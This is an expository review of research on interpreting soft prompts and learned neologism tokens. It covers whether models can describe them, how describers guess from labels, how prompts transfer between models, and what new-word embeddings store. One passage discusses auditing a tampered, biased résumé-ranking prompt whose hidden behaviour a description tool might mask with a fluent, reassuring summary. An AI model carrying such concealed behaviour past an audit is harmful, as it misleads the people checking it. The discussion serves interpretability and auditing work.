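The paper argues that the benefit is real but concentrated where the model is weakest, with gains of 4.1 points on aerial images and 2.6 on documents. That is plausible, because a model that already describes a kind of image well has less to learn from the soft prompt. But each of these categories contains only two datasets, and with seven categories, one could stand out by chance. Repeating the procedure with new soft prompts for the same aerial images would show whether the gain persists.

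### Asking in the right context

In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers tested verbalization without images. They trained prompts of ten vectors to make a small model either add or multiply the numbers in a short list, with no written instruction. With these prompts, the model gave the exact answer between 86% and 100% of the time.

When asked to elaborate on the vectors alone, the model produced incoherent fragments, including pieces of Hebrew and Greek. Nearest-token projection was no better, since all 40 vectors from the four prompts had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol.

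The answers changed when the researchers put numbers after the vectors, as in training. When they asked for the "task prompt" of an addition prompt followed by 53 and 93, the model replied "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" With a multiplication prompt, its reply mentioned multiplying. The vectors must have supplied the operation, because although a model might well guess addition from two bare numbers, that can't explain why the answer changed with the soft prompt.

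This suggests that asking a model about a soft prompt in isolation underestimates how well the model can describe it. A prompt trained to act on a list of numbers may have no clear effect when no numbers are given. InSPEcT and the translator both work without task input, so they may miss information that appears only in context.

The model may not have been describing the prompt. The vectors push it towards adding, and a model that is about to add two numbers is likely to write the word "sum". The reply would then be a by-product of doing the task, like the answer 146, from which we could also have worked out the operation. The reply still helps us identify the task, but it gives us little reason to expect that the model could report anything about a prompt that isn't visible in its answers.

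The descriptions were also unreliable, and prompts that performed better weren't described more accurately. The prompt for adding single digits was 96% accurate, but the model misdescribed it more often than any other prompt, as a request to continue a sequence. The appendix gives examples of these replies but no counts of each kind.

### How a describer can be right by guessing

The SOFT2HARD result is an instance of a wider problem. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which one model describes another's hidden states. They asked whether the descriptions contain "privileged" information, meaning information we could get only by looking inside the model.

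Their main test uses simple facts. A model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States. A second copy of the model, the describer, receives the hidden states from that run and has to name the country's currency. If it outputs "dollar", the first model's hidden states may have contained the currency, or they may have contained only the country's name and the describer may have supplied the currency from its own training.

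Li and colleagues therefore gave the describer the original text and the question, without any hidden states. With Llama 3.1, it answered correctly 64% of the time across six kinds of fact. Patchscopes, the technique behind InSPEcT, reached only 38%, even though it gave one answer per layer and got credit if any of them was correct. LIT, a method that trains the describer to answer questions about hidden states, also reached 64%. With Ministral, a model from Mistral, the describer scored 68% without hidden states, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

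They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states, and then asked the questions about the reconstruction. This did as well as LIT or better on four of the six kinds of fact, so the hidden states hold enough of the text for a describer to recover it and answer from its own knowledge. In another experiment, the describer had knowledge that the first model lacked. It tended to answer from that knowledge, and so described the first model inaccurately.

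Soft prompts differ from this case in that there is no original text for the describer to recover, but the task's labels can play the same role. Suppose the vectors reveal only the words "positive" and "negative". A model trained on millions of web pages will expand these into "Identify the sentiment of a text", because tasks with those labels are usually sentiment tasks. The description would be correct, but only the two labels would have come from the soft prompt.

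The translator has even more opportunity to guess. Every label set in its training data consisted of five closely related words, so after reading "piano" and "violin" from the vectors, it could add other instruments without reading them there. The "harp", "cello" and "banjo" in its answer look like such guesses, and some of its correct labels could be too. An earlier translator, trained on sets of unrelated labels, did worse on most of the standard tasks. On TREC, it named 33% of the labels, compared with 83% for the later one. Kongsomjit and colleagues attribute the difference to the related sets being more realistic, but training on those sets may also have taught the translator to guess labels it couldn't read from the vectors.

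Guessing can't fully explain the descriptions. The translator had to get something from the vectors to write about instruments for one prompt and medicines for another, and InSPEcT's descriptions improved as training changed the vectors. But it's uncertain how much of each description came from the vectors and how much was guessed. Tasks with misleading labels would help to measure this. If a soft prompt makes a model answer "positive" for long reviews and "negative" for short ones, a description based on the vectors should mention length, while a guess will mention sentiment.

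### The task and the way the prompt solves it

A correct description of the task can still leave out how the soft prompt makes the model do it. Kongsomjit and colleagues tried their translator on a prompt trained to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. It output the rule that a review is "deceptive" if it is a fake meant to deceive readers, and "truthful" otherwise. This is accurate but wouldn't help anyone spot a fake review. The soft prompt must have made the model respond to some feature of the text, perhaps the amount of detail or how enthusiastic the language is, but the translation doesn't mention any.

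Kongsomjit and colleagues noticed that translations of such real tasks were often brief and lacked relevant details. They think the translator learned the wrong style, omitting details to produce smoother text, and that further training could correct this.

A deeper cause may lie in the training data. One soft prompt for the hotel reviews might rely on the amount of detail, and another on a brand name that happens to be common in the fake reviews. The translator's training text is the same for both, because it describes the task. Any sentence about how a particular prompt works would count as an error. Training therefore teaches the translator to ignore the differences between prompts for the same task, and more data of this kind would teach it to do so more thoroughly.

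This limits its use for auditing. Given the biased résumé-ranking prompt that Khashabi and colleagues imagined, a translator trained on official task descriptions would tend to return the official description. The customer would get a fluent, reassuring text even if nobody had tampered with the vectors.

InSPEcT doesn't have this problem, since it involves no training on task descriptions, and researchers can use its target prompt to ask about features directly. To give a translator the same ability, they would need soft prompts whose methods they already know. They could make these by planting shortcuts in the soft prompts' training data, such as a word that always goes with one answer, and then train the translator to produce a description of each shortcut. They could then test whether the translator can name a kind of shortcut it was not trained on.

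## Does a soft prompt carry its meaning to another model?

A written instruction usually works in more than one language model, because the models learned from much the same language. Trying a soft prompt in a model it wasn't trained for is therefore a way to test whether it carries meaning without having to interpret its vectors. If it works there, the vectors probably contain something that both models can use. If it doesn't, the prompt may rely on peculiarities of the original model that a description of the task would leave out.

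Written prompts don't always work on another model either. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened written prompts as far as possible for each of six models, then ran each shortened prompt on the other five. Prompts shortened for Gemma-2-9B met the task's requirements 96.7% of the time on the other models, and those for Mistral-Small-24B did so 88.8% of the time. Prompts shortened for the remaining four models transferred less well.

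Hard prompts found by a search algorithm also lose some of their effect on other models. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) studied prompts from AutoPrompt, an algorithm that searches for tokens that draw facts out of a model. The prompts beat handwritten ones on the model used in the search, but did worse on other models. When the researchers used a mix of several models in the search, the prompts generalized well and contained a larger share of real English words.

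### Why copying the vectors fails

A soft prompt often cannot be copied into another model because the two models use vectors of different sizes. For example, Gemma-2-2B uses 2,304 numbers per vector and Gemma-3-4B uses 2,560.

Even if two models' embeddings are the same size, the number at a given position can play a different role in each model. Suppose we swapped the first two numbers in every embedding of a model and rearranged its weights to match. The model would behave exactly as before, but a soft prompt trained on the original would now have the first two numbers of each vector in the wrong order. Separately trained models differ in far more complicated ways.

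Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, measured how much accuracy soft prompts lose when copied to another model. They trained prompts of five vectors on RoBERTa and a similar model, BERT, for 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. With these prompts, the models they were trained for answered between 41% and 52% of questions correctly. When the prompts were copied between a BERT and a RoBERTa model with vectors of the same size, accuracy was 0.5% or less in three of four cases and 6.3% in the other.

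This tells us little about soft prompts in particular, because the embeddings of ordinary words also fail to transfer. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B both use vectors of 2,560 numbers, so embeddings can be copied directly from one to the other. When Kielian and colleagues copied Qwen3's embeddings for 82,663 shared tokens into Gemma-3, rescaling them to the usual length, accuracy on two-option questions fell from 78.7% to 49.4%, which is chance level. The two models share these tokens but use different vectors for them.

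Copying a soft prompt can work between closely related models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that prompts trained for Qwen3-VL-8B raised that model's average detection score by 3.9 points and, without conversion, raised the newer Qwen3.5-9B's by 0.8 points. The two models may have similar embedding spaces. But the prompt vectors started as plain space characters, which might have helped the newer model just as much.

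### Early attempts to convert prompts

A learned map converts vectors from one model's space to another's. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a two-layer neural network to convert prompts of 100 vectors from RoBERTa-large (330 million parameters) to T5-XXL (11 billion). They trained one version to reproduce the prompt that T5 had learned for the same task, and another to produce whatever vectors made T5 do the task well.

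These are T5's accuracies when the network was trained on judging opinions in laptop reviews. The last column, MNLI, is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Prompt given to T5 | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews | SST-2 film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 19.8% | 17.0% | 49.0% | 31.8% |
| Converted, trained to match T5's own prompt | 76.6% | 17.5% | 49.0% | 31.8% |
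| Converted, trained on T5's performance | 80.3% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 32.4% |
| T5's own prompt for the task | 76.6% | 88.1% | 97.4% | 90.5% |

The first method worked only on the task it was trained on. Its network had about 79 million weights in the first layer alone and was trained on prompts for a single task, so it could memorize the right output.

The second method looks much better, but the network may have learned to produce a good T5 prompt for judging reviews regardless of its input. Su and colleagues found that a prompt for one kind of review often works on others within the same model, so a single fixed prompt could explain most of the third row. It would also explain the failure on MNLI. Giving the network an untrained RoBERTa prompt would show how much the trained one contributed.

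A map fitted only on words avoids this problem, because it never receives any information about the task. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of a shared token in the first model and *y*ᵢ is its embedding in the second, the method of least squares finds the matrix

$$W=\arg\min_{W}\sum_i\lVert x_iW-y_i\rVert^2$$

Multiplying a soft prompt's vectors by *W* then gives a prompt for the second model, if a conversion that works for words also works for prompts.

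*Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) tested whether soft prompts still work when converted for another model, using two sizes of T5 and three kinds of conversion, each based on about 4,000 tokens. On SST-2, the smaller models averaged 59.2% with no prompt, 56.3% with random vectors, 64.7% with a converted prompt and 92.3% with a prompt of their own. This scoring only compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers. When the models could write freely, the converted prompts scored zero because the models tended to write something other than a permitted answer.

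The smaller size included copies trained from different random seeds. Only 44% of the SST-2 prompts converted between models of that size did better than no prompt. Converting a prompt can therefore fail even between models with the same design and nearly the same training.

### Using words as coordinates

Wu and colleagues also used shared words, but they didn't fit a matrix. They described each prompt vector *v* by its cosine similarity to 8,192 tokens that the models share, called anchors:

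$$r(v)=\big(\cos(v,a_1),\;\cos(v,a_2),\;\ldots,\;\cos(v,a_k)\big)$$

They then searched the second model's space for a vector whose cosines with the same words were similar to the original's. If the original has a cosine of 0.2 with "city" and −0.1 with "blue", the new vector should have roughly the same. Finally, they rescaled the new vectors to match the spread of the second model's word embeddings.

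The best single source was the smaller RoBERTa model. Averaging its results over the five other models, which included two versions of a related model called ALBERT, gives these figures for the factual questions:

| What the other models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.0% |
| The nearest tokens of RoBERTa's prompt | 11.5% |
| RoBERTa's prompt, converted by a neural network fitted on words | 17.4% |
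| RoBERTa's prompt, converted through anchor words | 27.0% |
| Prompts written by people | 25.9% |
| Soft prompts trained for each model | 46.1% |

This is the best evidence that a soft prompt can carry something from one model to another. The converted prompt worked about as well as a handwritten one, even though the conversion used no examples of the task. It also kept much more than the nearest tokens did, so a vector's similarities to thousands of words can be informative even when its closest word is not.

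The information that carried over may still have been fairly crude. A prompt that conveyed only "name a city" could get some birthplaces right, because a few large cities are the answer to many such questions. The method also doesn't show that the vectors are made of word meanings, because the cosines to 8,192 varied words are enough to determine any direction in RoBERTa's 768 dimensions, even one that has no meaning.

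### Vectors that land near words and still fail

The speech experiments by Kielian and colleagues are a useful test because we know which sentence each series of vectors came from. The researchers took speech vectors that one language model could transcribe and converted them for a second model with a linear map, which they call a bridge.

They fitted some bridges on 80% of the tokens the two models share, using either least squares or a map that can essentially only rotate the embeddings. They trained others on text, by converting the embeddings of a passage and adjusting the bridge until the second model could reproduce the passage. None of these bridges had received any audio, and all failed. Across 113 combinations of bridge and speech adapter, virtually none of the 628,167 transcriptions had a word error rate below 50%. The best bridge fitted on tokens had an error rate of 108%, which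 is possible because inserted words count as errors.

One reason is probably that tokens provide little information about the directions the speech vectors use most. Suppose tokens vary widely in their first coordinate and hardly at all in their second. A least-squares map fitted to them will convert the first coordinate but may shrink the second almost to zero. A speech vector of (0.2, 3) then becomes about (0.2, 0). Stretching it back to its original length gives about (3, 0), which points the same way as many words but has lost nearly everything that distinguished it. A rotation doesn't shrink the second coordinate, but the tokens still provide little information about which direction it should map to.

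Something like this seems to have happened with the least-squares bridges whose output Kielian and colleagues rescaled to match the average and spread of real embeddings. These bridges produced the vectors that were almost as near to real tokens as tokens are to one another. For the bridge from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3, 57.9% of the vectors' squared length lay along the vocabulary's 64 main directions, compared with 13.8% for real tokens, and the word error rate was 273%.

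When the researchers trained a bridge on the speech vectors themselves, the error rate in Gemma-3 was 3.22%, about the same as in Gemma-2. The converted vectors were not close to any of the 5,000 real tokens in the comparison, with no cosine above 0.16. They were much closer to the vectors that an adapter trained directly for Gemma-3 produced from the same audio, with a median cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.08 for the failed bridge.

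A vector's closeness to word embeddings is therefore a poor measure of its legibility. Nearest-token projection would find close matches for the failed vectors, from which Gemma-3 could get no sentence, but only distant matches for the vectors Gemma-3 transcribed almost perfectly. Keeping soft prompts near words didn't clearly help them transfer either. Lester and colleagues tried this with Khashabi and colleagues' penalty, using a written description of the task as the target text. The converted prompts beat the model without a prompt 61% of the time, compared with 56% for prompts initialized from answer words, but their average accuracy was lower, 63.9% against 69.2%.

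The successful bridge has the same weakness as Su and colleagues' second method. Kielian and colleagues point out that its success doesn't by itself show that the two models' spaces are related, because the bridge needed recordings with transcripts and training through Gemma-3, just as a new adapter would. Bridges trained on vectors from one speech encoder also failed completely on the other encoder's vectors in 14 of 16 tests, and worked only partly in the other two. A bridge trained on both encoders' vectors worked for both, so a single linear map can handle the two encoders.

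### Do two prompts for the same task agree?

Prompts trained separately for the same task are only partly similar, even within one model, which suggests that training doesn't always find the same content. Su and colleagues compared prompts trained with three random seeds. In T5-XXL, the cosine similarity between whole prompts averaged 0.29 for the same task and 0.03 for different tasks. In RoBERTa-large, the averages were 0.48 and 0.32, so much of the similarity there was unrelated to the task.

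This agreement depends on comparing vectors in the same position. When the researchers compared every vector in one prompt with every vector in the other, the same-task averages fell to 0.04 in T5 and 0.02 in RoBERTa. Two prompts for the same task are therefore measurably similar but far from interchangeable.

Su and colleagues also compared which of the model's neurons, its internal units, each prompt activated. On a scale where identical patterns score 1, prompts for the same task scored 0.62 in T5 and prompts for different tasks scored 0.46. This similarity in activation was also somewhat better than the vectors' positions at predicting whether a prompt for one task would work on another. They conclude that how a prompt stimulates the model matters more than where its vectors lie. However, they measured neurons in the last three layers, at the position where the model produces its answer.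 Prompts that favour the same answer words should look similar there, even if they work differently in earlier layers.

Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, also tested agreement by subtracting each prompt's starting values from its trained values and adding the difference to a different random start. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting prompts averaged 89.7% on eight language tasks, compared with 89.6% for the originals. In a small T5 model, the corresponding averages were 84.0% and 84.5%. However, the T5 score on TREC, a question classification task, fell from 95.5% to 26.5%.

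The experiment shows that the start often contributes little to the finished prompt's effect, but not that training makes the same change from every start. If the change is much larger than the starting values, adding it to any start gives nearly the same prompt. Belanec and colleagues found that prompts trained from different starts perform about equally well but don't necessarily point in the same direction.

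A bridge trained on one adapter may not work well on another, even when the two adapters' vectors agree strongly. Kielian and colleagues trained pairs of speech adapters from the same starting values but with different algorithms. For the same moment of audio, the two Whisper adapters produced vectors with a median cosine of 0.61. Yet a bridge trained on one adapter had an error rate of 40.5% on the other, partly because it led to 286 empty transcriptions.

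### Private content or a poor map?

When a soft prompt fails after conversion to another model, its content may be usable only by the first model, or the conversion may have lost content that both models could use.

Some evidence suggests that soft prompts contain information specific to the model they were trained on. In Lester and colleagues' experiments, prompts were within 2.25% of their best accuracy after 2,000 training steps, but prompts converted for another model became less reliable as training continued to 20,000 steps. The later steps seem to have fitted the prompt to quirks of its own model while adding little to its performance. Wu and colleagues found that combining prompts from two models usually transferred better than using one, which would make sense if each prompt contains something specific to its model. They also found that prompts from larger source models transferred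 less well, and suggest that larger models leave more room for model-specific solutions. Among the T5 models, however, prompts from the larger size transferred to the smaller one somewhat better than prompts from another model of the smaller size.

In the speech results, the vectors certainly contained a sentence that both models could write, but every map fitted on words or text lost it. Someone who tried only those maps might have concluded that the vectors meant nothing outside the first model. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the content is private to one model. If the map learned nothing about the task, though, a successful transfer is good evidence of shared content. Wu and colleagues' results meet that condition, so at least some soft prompts contain both shared and private content.

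A better test would be to fit the map on soft prompts instead of words. Researchers could train prompts for many tasks in two models, fit a map on most of the pairs, and test it on kinds of tasks they had left out. They would also need to convert untrained prompts, to check that the map wasn't supplying the answer itself. If only the trained prompts worked after conversion, the two models would have to share some way of representing tasks, even if it had little to do with the positions of word embeddings.

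## What can be read into a newly learned word?

People can ask a model what a neologism means because they can use the new word in a question. Asking about a soft prompt is awkward because it is a block of vectors in front of the text, with no name and no place in a sentence.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed using new words to communicate with models about concepts that English has no word for. They argue that people and models divide up the world differently, and that familiar labels hide this. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. We may assume from the name that the unit matches our own idea of sentiment, and we would be more likely to check if it had a new name.

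### How a model learns a new word

In their neologism learning paper (ICLR 2026), Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for Gemma 3 4B covering seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and very short answers. For each concept, they took 700 questions from LIMA, a varied collection, and added to each the sentence "Give me a ~concept answer", with the new token in place of "~concept".

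Each question came with two answers. A stronger model wrote the chosen answer under an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". The rejected answer was in Gemma's usual style. Training adjusts the new embedding to favour the chosen answers, using a loss that can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(r^{+}-r^{-})\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r^{+}\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

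Here *r*⁺ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, *r*⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and β is a fixed scale. Before training, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are both zero and the loss is 1.39. With β at 0.2, the loss is 0.18 when *r*⁺ has risen to 10 and *r*⁻ has fallen to −5.

The loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers. No training example explains the word, and nothing rewards the model for describing it correctly. Any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers can affect the embedding, even one the researchers didn't intend.

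On 100 new questions, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. Unlike a soft prompt placed before every input, a new word affects the model only when someone writes it, so the model otherwise behaves as usual.

The new word also takes the place of an adjective, but it need not work like one. If the training sentence never changes, the vector can act as a switch that sits between "Give me a" and "answer". Hewitt and colleagues found some signs of this. Averaged over five concepts, words trained on one sentence closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, 75% in differently worded requests, and 52% in requests that combined two new words. After training on ten positive wordings and six negated ones, the figures were 94%, 96% and 76%. Those runs were also about ten times longer, so the variety may not explain all of the improvement.

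### The "lack" answer

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and similar words. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the researchers had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and at first took "lack" for a negative result.

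When Hewitt and colleagues removed the new token and wrote "Give me a lack answer" instead, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, which had never received the new embedding. Their median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that causes similar behaviour in models.

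Like a misleading nearest word, "lack" looks unrelated. But projection picks the nearest word by position alone, and that word may just be the initialization token. Gemma produced "lack" after processing the new embedding in a sentence, and the word then passed a plug-in evaluation as ordinary text. Wayward prompts are the opposite case, because their readings can make sense to a person without reproducing the effect.

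By sentence count, "lack" closed about 65% of the gap to the training answers. Later tests of other words in the same sentence are evidence against the idea that any odd request would confuse Gemma into writing less. "Record" left the average at 42.8 sentences, and "citation" only reduced it to 37.1. But "text" reduced it to 17.7, nearly as far as "lack" did. So a word can do moderately well on this test without being a synonym for brevity in any useful sense.

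The "machine-only" part has been tested less. The researchers saw no link between "lack" and short answers, but they don't report asking people to write a "lack answer", and people might also leave things out if asked.

"Lack" was also an unusually successful synonym. Across the seven concepts, the synonym Gemma gave most often closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best one closed 39%. Longer descriptions closed 83%. To produce them, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into one instruction.

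### Name, starting word, intention and behaviour

The "meaning" of a token such as "~short" can refer to the string people type, the word whose embedding initialized the vector, the concept the trainer had in mind, or the behaviour the model learned, and these can all differ.

The token's name is only for people, since the model receives the embedding instead. In the "lack" experiment, the model took a token named "~singlesentence" for Ancient Greek, which would be unlikely if it could read the letters. But the people who judge the model's descriptions already know what they hope to find, and a descriptive name can still mislead them, so a meaningless name would be safer.

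The starting word has a much greater effect on what the model writes. Hewitt and colleagues started three of their words from "accurate" and four from "single", which they chose as neutral. Many of the synonyms seem to come from those choices.

| Intended behaviour | Starting word | Some synonyms Gemma gave | Gap closed by the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 58% |
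| Single-sentence answers | accurate | statement, declaration, record, text | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 33% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |

The word for using "like" is the clearest case. In its training sentence, it raised "like" to 9.3% of the words in Gemma's answers, slightly more than in the training data, but its synonyms are all synonyms of "single". So the same vector produced the trained behaviour in one sentence and mostly the meaning of its starting word in another. The flattery synonyms look like a mixture, since "unrivaled" and "unique" are both flattering and close to "single". When Gemma described the word for single-sentence answers, it gave an example of an "accurate" answer, although the question didn't contain the word "accurate".

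This also affects the plug-in scores. "Give me an accurate answer" closes 27% of the gap for short answers, and "exact", the most common synonym, closes 36%. Most of that 36% could therefore reflect the starting word. Synonyms that recur across several unrelated starting points would be more trustworthy, as with nearest words.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found a different result with Mistral 7B. They initialized the embedding for "~short" with the one for "general", but the model gave the synonyms "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct", none of which resembles "general". The starting word therefore doesn't always dominate, although the two experiments used different models. "Momentary" and "fleeting" refer to time rather than text length. The embedding may have captured a broad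 idea of shortness, or the model may have generated "brief" and continued with words that often appear with it.

A model can also learn something different from what the trainer intended. Park and colleagues wanted answers under 50 words, and their training answers averaged 41.2. With "~short", Mistral's answers averaged 53.0 words, compared with 303.1 normally. The model had learned to write much less but not to keep to the limit, which its answers often exceeded.

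A description can get an excellent score while describing a different behaviour from the one the word was trained on. For the word trained on wrong answers, the condensed description was an instruction to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. As a prompt, it closed 127% of the gap, because a judge scored its answers 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, against 7.8 for the new word and 7.6 for the training data. A random word is a wrong answer to almost any question, but the training instruction was to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. A single score for wrongness doesn't distinguish between these behaviours.

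### Does training in sentences make a vector describable?

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* directly compares the two ways of training. One version of each prompt came before the user's message, as usual. The conciseness prompt whose nearest words were unrelated to conciseness was trained this way. The other version, called contextualized, filled the blank in a sentence that varied during training: "Be ___", "Act ___", "Please ___", "You should ___", or the blank alone.

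The contextualized conciseness prompt reproduced the effect of "Be concise" about as well as the usual one. When asked what the usual prompt meant, the model gave several answers, including "Rewrite", and only one mentioned conciseness. For the contextualized prompt, every answer was correct, and one was exactly "Be concise."

When the instruction was to answer in Spanish, the usual version made the model write its descriptions in Spanish, while the contextualized version led it to write "Please respond in Spanish." A reader could infer the behaviour from either reply, but only the contextualized version led the model to state the instruction instead of following it.

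For a third target, which had no written original, the project altered the model's internal activity to make it write like a brooding literary narrator, then trained prompts to imitate the result. The contextualized version closed 66% of the gap and the usual one 76%, so training in sentences may have weakened the effect. The model's descriptions of the contextualized version included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", a name it seems to have made up.

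*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), an earlier summary of the project, acknowledges that no single description captures this behaviour. A plug-in evaluation would be especially useful here because we don't know how much of the style the plain-text prompt "Emulate J.G. Ballard" would produce. "Be concise" doesn't need that test because it is the original instruction.

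The project also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. At layer 17, the written instruction "Be concise" activated 532 features. The usual soft prompt shared 5 of them, mostly ones that respond to noise and anomalies. The contextualized prompt shared 36, including features for conciseness and brevity. It still lacked 93% of the instruction's features, even though it had almost the same effect on the model's predictions as the instruction.

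The comparison is less convincing for the literary style. The usual prompt had only 21 active features and shared all of them with the target, while the contextualized prompt shared 73 of its 92. The overlap grew because more features were active, even though a smaller share of them matched. One feature that appeared for all the contextualized prompts responds to the position of a command verb, so a sentence like "Be ___" might activate it whatever fills the gap. Testing a random vector in the same sentence would show whether training contributed to the activation.

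*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests that training in sentences also explains why models can describe neologisms. It gives "What does [neologism] mean?" as an example of a training sentence, but Hewitt and colleagues asked such questions only after training. The explanation could still be right, because their training prompts, such as "Give me a ~concept answer", also put the neologism in a sentence.

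Training in sentences can't be the whole explanation, though. The word for using "like" was trained in a sentence, but its synonyms still described "single". Sentences aren't always necessary either, since InSPEcT and the translator built by Kongsomjit and colleagues recovered descriptions from ordinary soft prompts. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that training in sentences helps a model answer direct questions about a vector.

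Even this rests on one small model and a few targets. It is also hard to separate the effect of the training from that of the question's wording. When the question places a vector in the gap in "Please ___", the sentence marks the vector as an instruction. To separate the two effects, researchers could put an ordinary soft prompt into such a sentence only when asking about it, and ask about a contextualized prompt with no sentence around it. If the ordinary prompt became readable, the wording would explain much of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

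### What does a new word store?

A new embedding might itself store information, or it might direct the model to information already in its weights. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained new words on texts about a concept instead of examples of behaviour. They replaced the concept's name with the new token throughout the text, then adjusted the embedding to help Llama 3.1 8B predict that text.

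One experiment compared a real tower with an invented one. The text for the Eiffel Tower was its Wikipedia article, and the text for the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo, was a 35-page article written by another model. The name "Austral Tower" was added in brackets after each occurrence of the token for the invented tower so that the model could learn the name, which it couldn't have read from the token's string.

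With the Eiffel Tower token, the model named the right builder and location and wrote accurate summaries. With the Austral Tower token, it placed the tower in Montevideo when asked directly, but invented a builder with a plausible Uruguayan name and gave wrong dates and heights. Its joke about the Austral Tower was nearly the same as its joke about the Eiffel Tower. When given a sentence to complete with the tower's location, it ranked Buenos Aires above Montevideo.

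Sastre and Rosá conclude that a newly learned token conveys a theme but doesn't reliably convey new facts. The vector supplied something like "famous tower in Uruguay", and the model filled in the rest. A reader can't tell which details came from the vector, and the same problem arises when a describer guesses a task from its labels.

A vector may be able to hold more than this. Sastre and Rosá cite earlier work in which a single vector, trained on one text, made a frozen model reproduce that text exactly. The tower tokens had to help with many different passages at once, and were trained for only three passes through their texts, compared with at least 200 for the other concepts in the paper. Longer training might have stored more facts, but a model that can recite a text can't necessarily use it to answer questions.

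For a concept the model already has, the learned embedding can work better than the concept's usual name. In recasting, a teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in corrected form without pointing out the error. The model recast 62% of 215 faulty answers from learners of English when the prompt used the new token, but only 17% when it used the word "recasting". With the full definitions in the prompt, the model recast 94%, but it also often corrected answers that contained no mistake.

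Sastre and Rosá also report that negating the token has the reverse effect, but this is less certain. Compared with giving no instruction about corrections, telling the model not to use the technique "to correct mistakes" reduced corrections of any kind from 47% to 28%. Most of the drop was in explicit corrections, while recasts fell only from 23% to 20%. The model may have responded only to being told not to correct mistakes, and replacing the token with a nonsense word would test this.

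In *Skill Neologisms* (ICML 2026), Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar tried to teach procedures through new words. Each word consists of 20 vectors, so it is closer to a soft prompt inside a sentence than to a single new token. They first trained a small model to perform seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting the digits or adding one to each. Then they froze the model and trained words for two more operations. One shifts every digit one place to the right and moves the last digit to the front. The other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1.

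During training, each new word appeared with every old operation except one, and the test combined it with the one left out. The researchers compared the new words with a soft prompt of 20 vectors placed before the input, with the same starting values. Both were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but the new words did better on unfamiliar ones. This is direct evidence that a vector's place in the input affects what it learns, although the test measured how well the vector combines with other words, not how well the model can describe it.

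In one set of runs, the odd-and-even word averaged 85% accuracy with operations it hadn't appeared with. The shifting word averaged 72%, but only 52% and 46% with the two sorting operations. In half of the sorting tests, the model had to shift the digits before sorting them, so the shift didn't affect the answer. For example, shifting 472 gives 247, and sorting either number in ascending order gives 247. A word that did nothing would therefore score about 50%, so these results don't show that the shifting word combines with sorting.

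Berthon and colleagues also found that two separately trained words could work together. When prompted with words for "modus ponens" and "statistical syllogism", two forms of argument, Llama 3.2 3B wrote short texts that used both forms. However, the prompts also contained a definition and an example of each form, so the model didn't have to get the meaning from the vectors alone.

Ordinary words can direct a model to a procedure too. Berthon and colleagues gave four open models three worked examples of XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the word "XOR" helped more than adding a correct definition. For XNOR, an operation with a rarer name that outputs 1 when the bits match, neither the word nor the definition helped. The models had probably learned the procedure for XOR from many texts that used the word. A correct description of XOR would therefore also do poorly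 in a plug-in evaluation.

### Brief, curt or unformatted?

Suppose we train a word called "~short" on concise answers, with the model's usual long answers as the rejected ones. The usual answers are probably also friendlier and contain more lists and headings. The word could therefore come to mean "brief" or "curt", or it could make the model leave out lists and headings, which would also shorten its answers.

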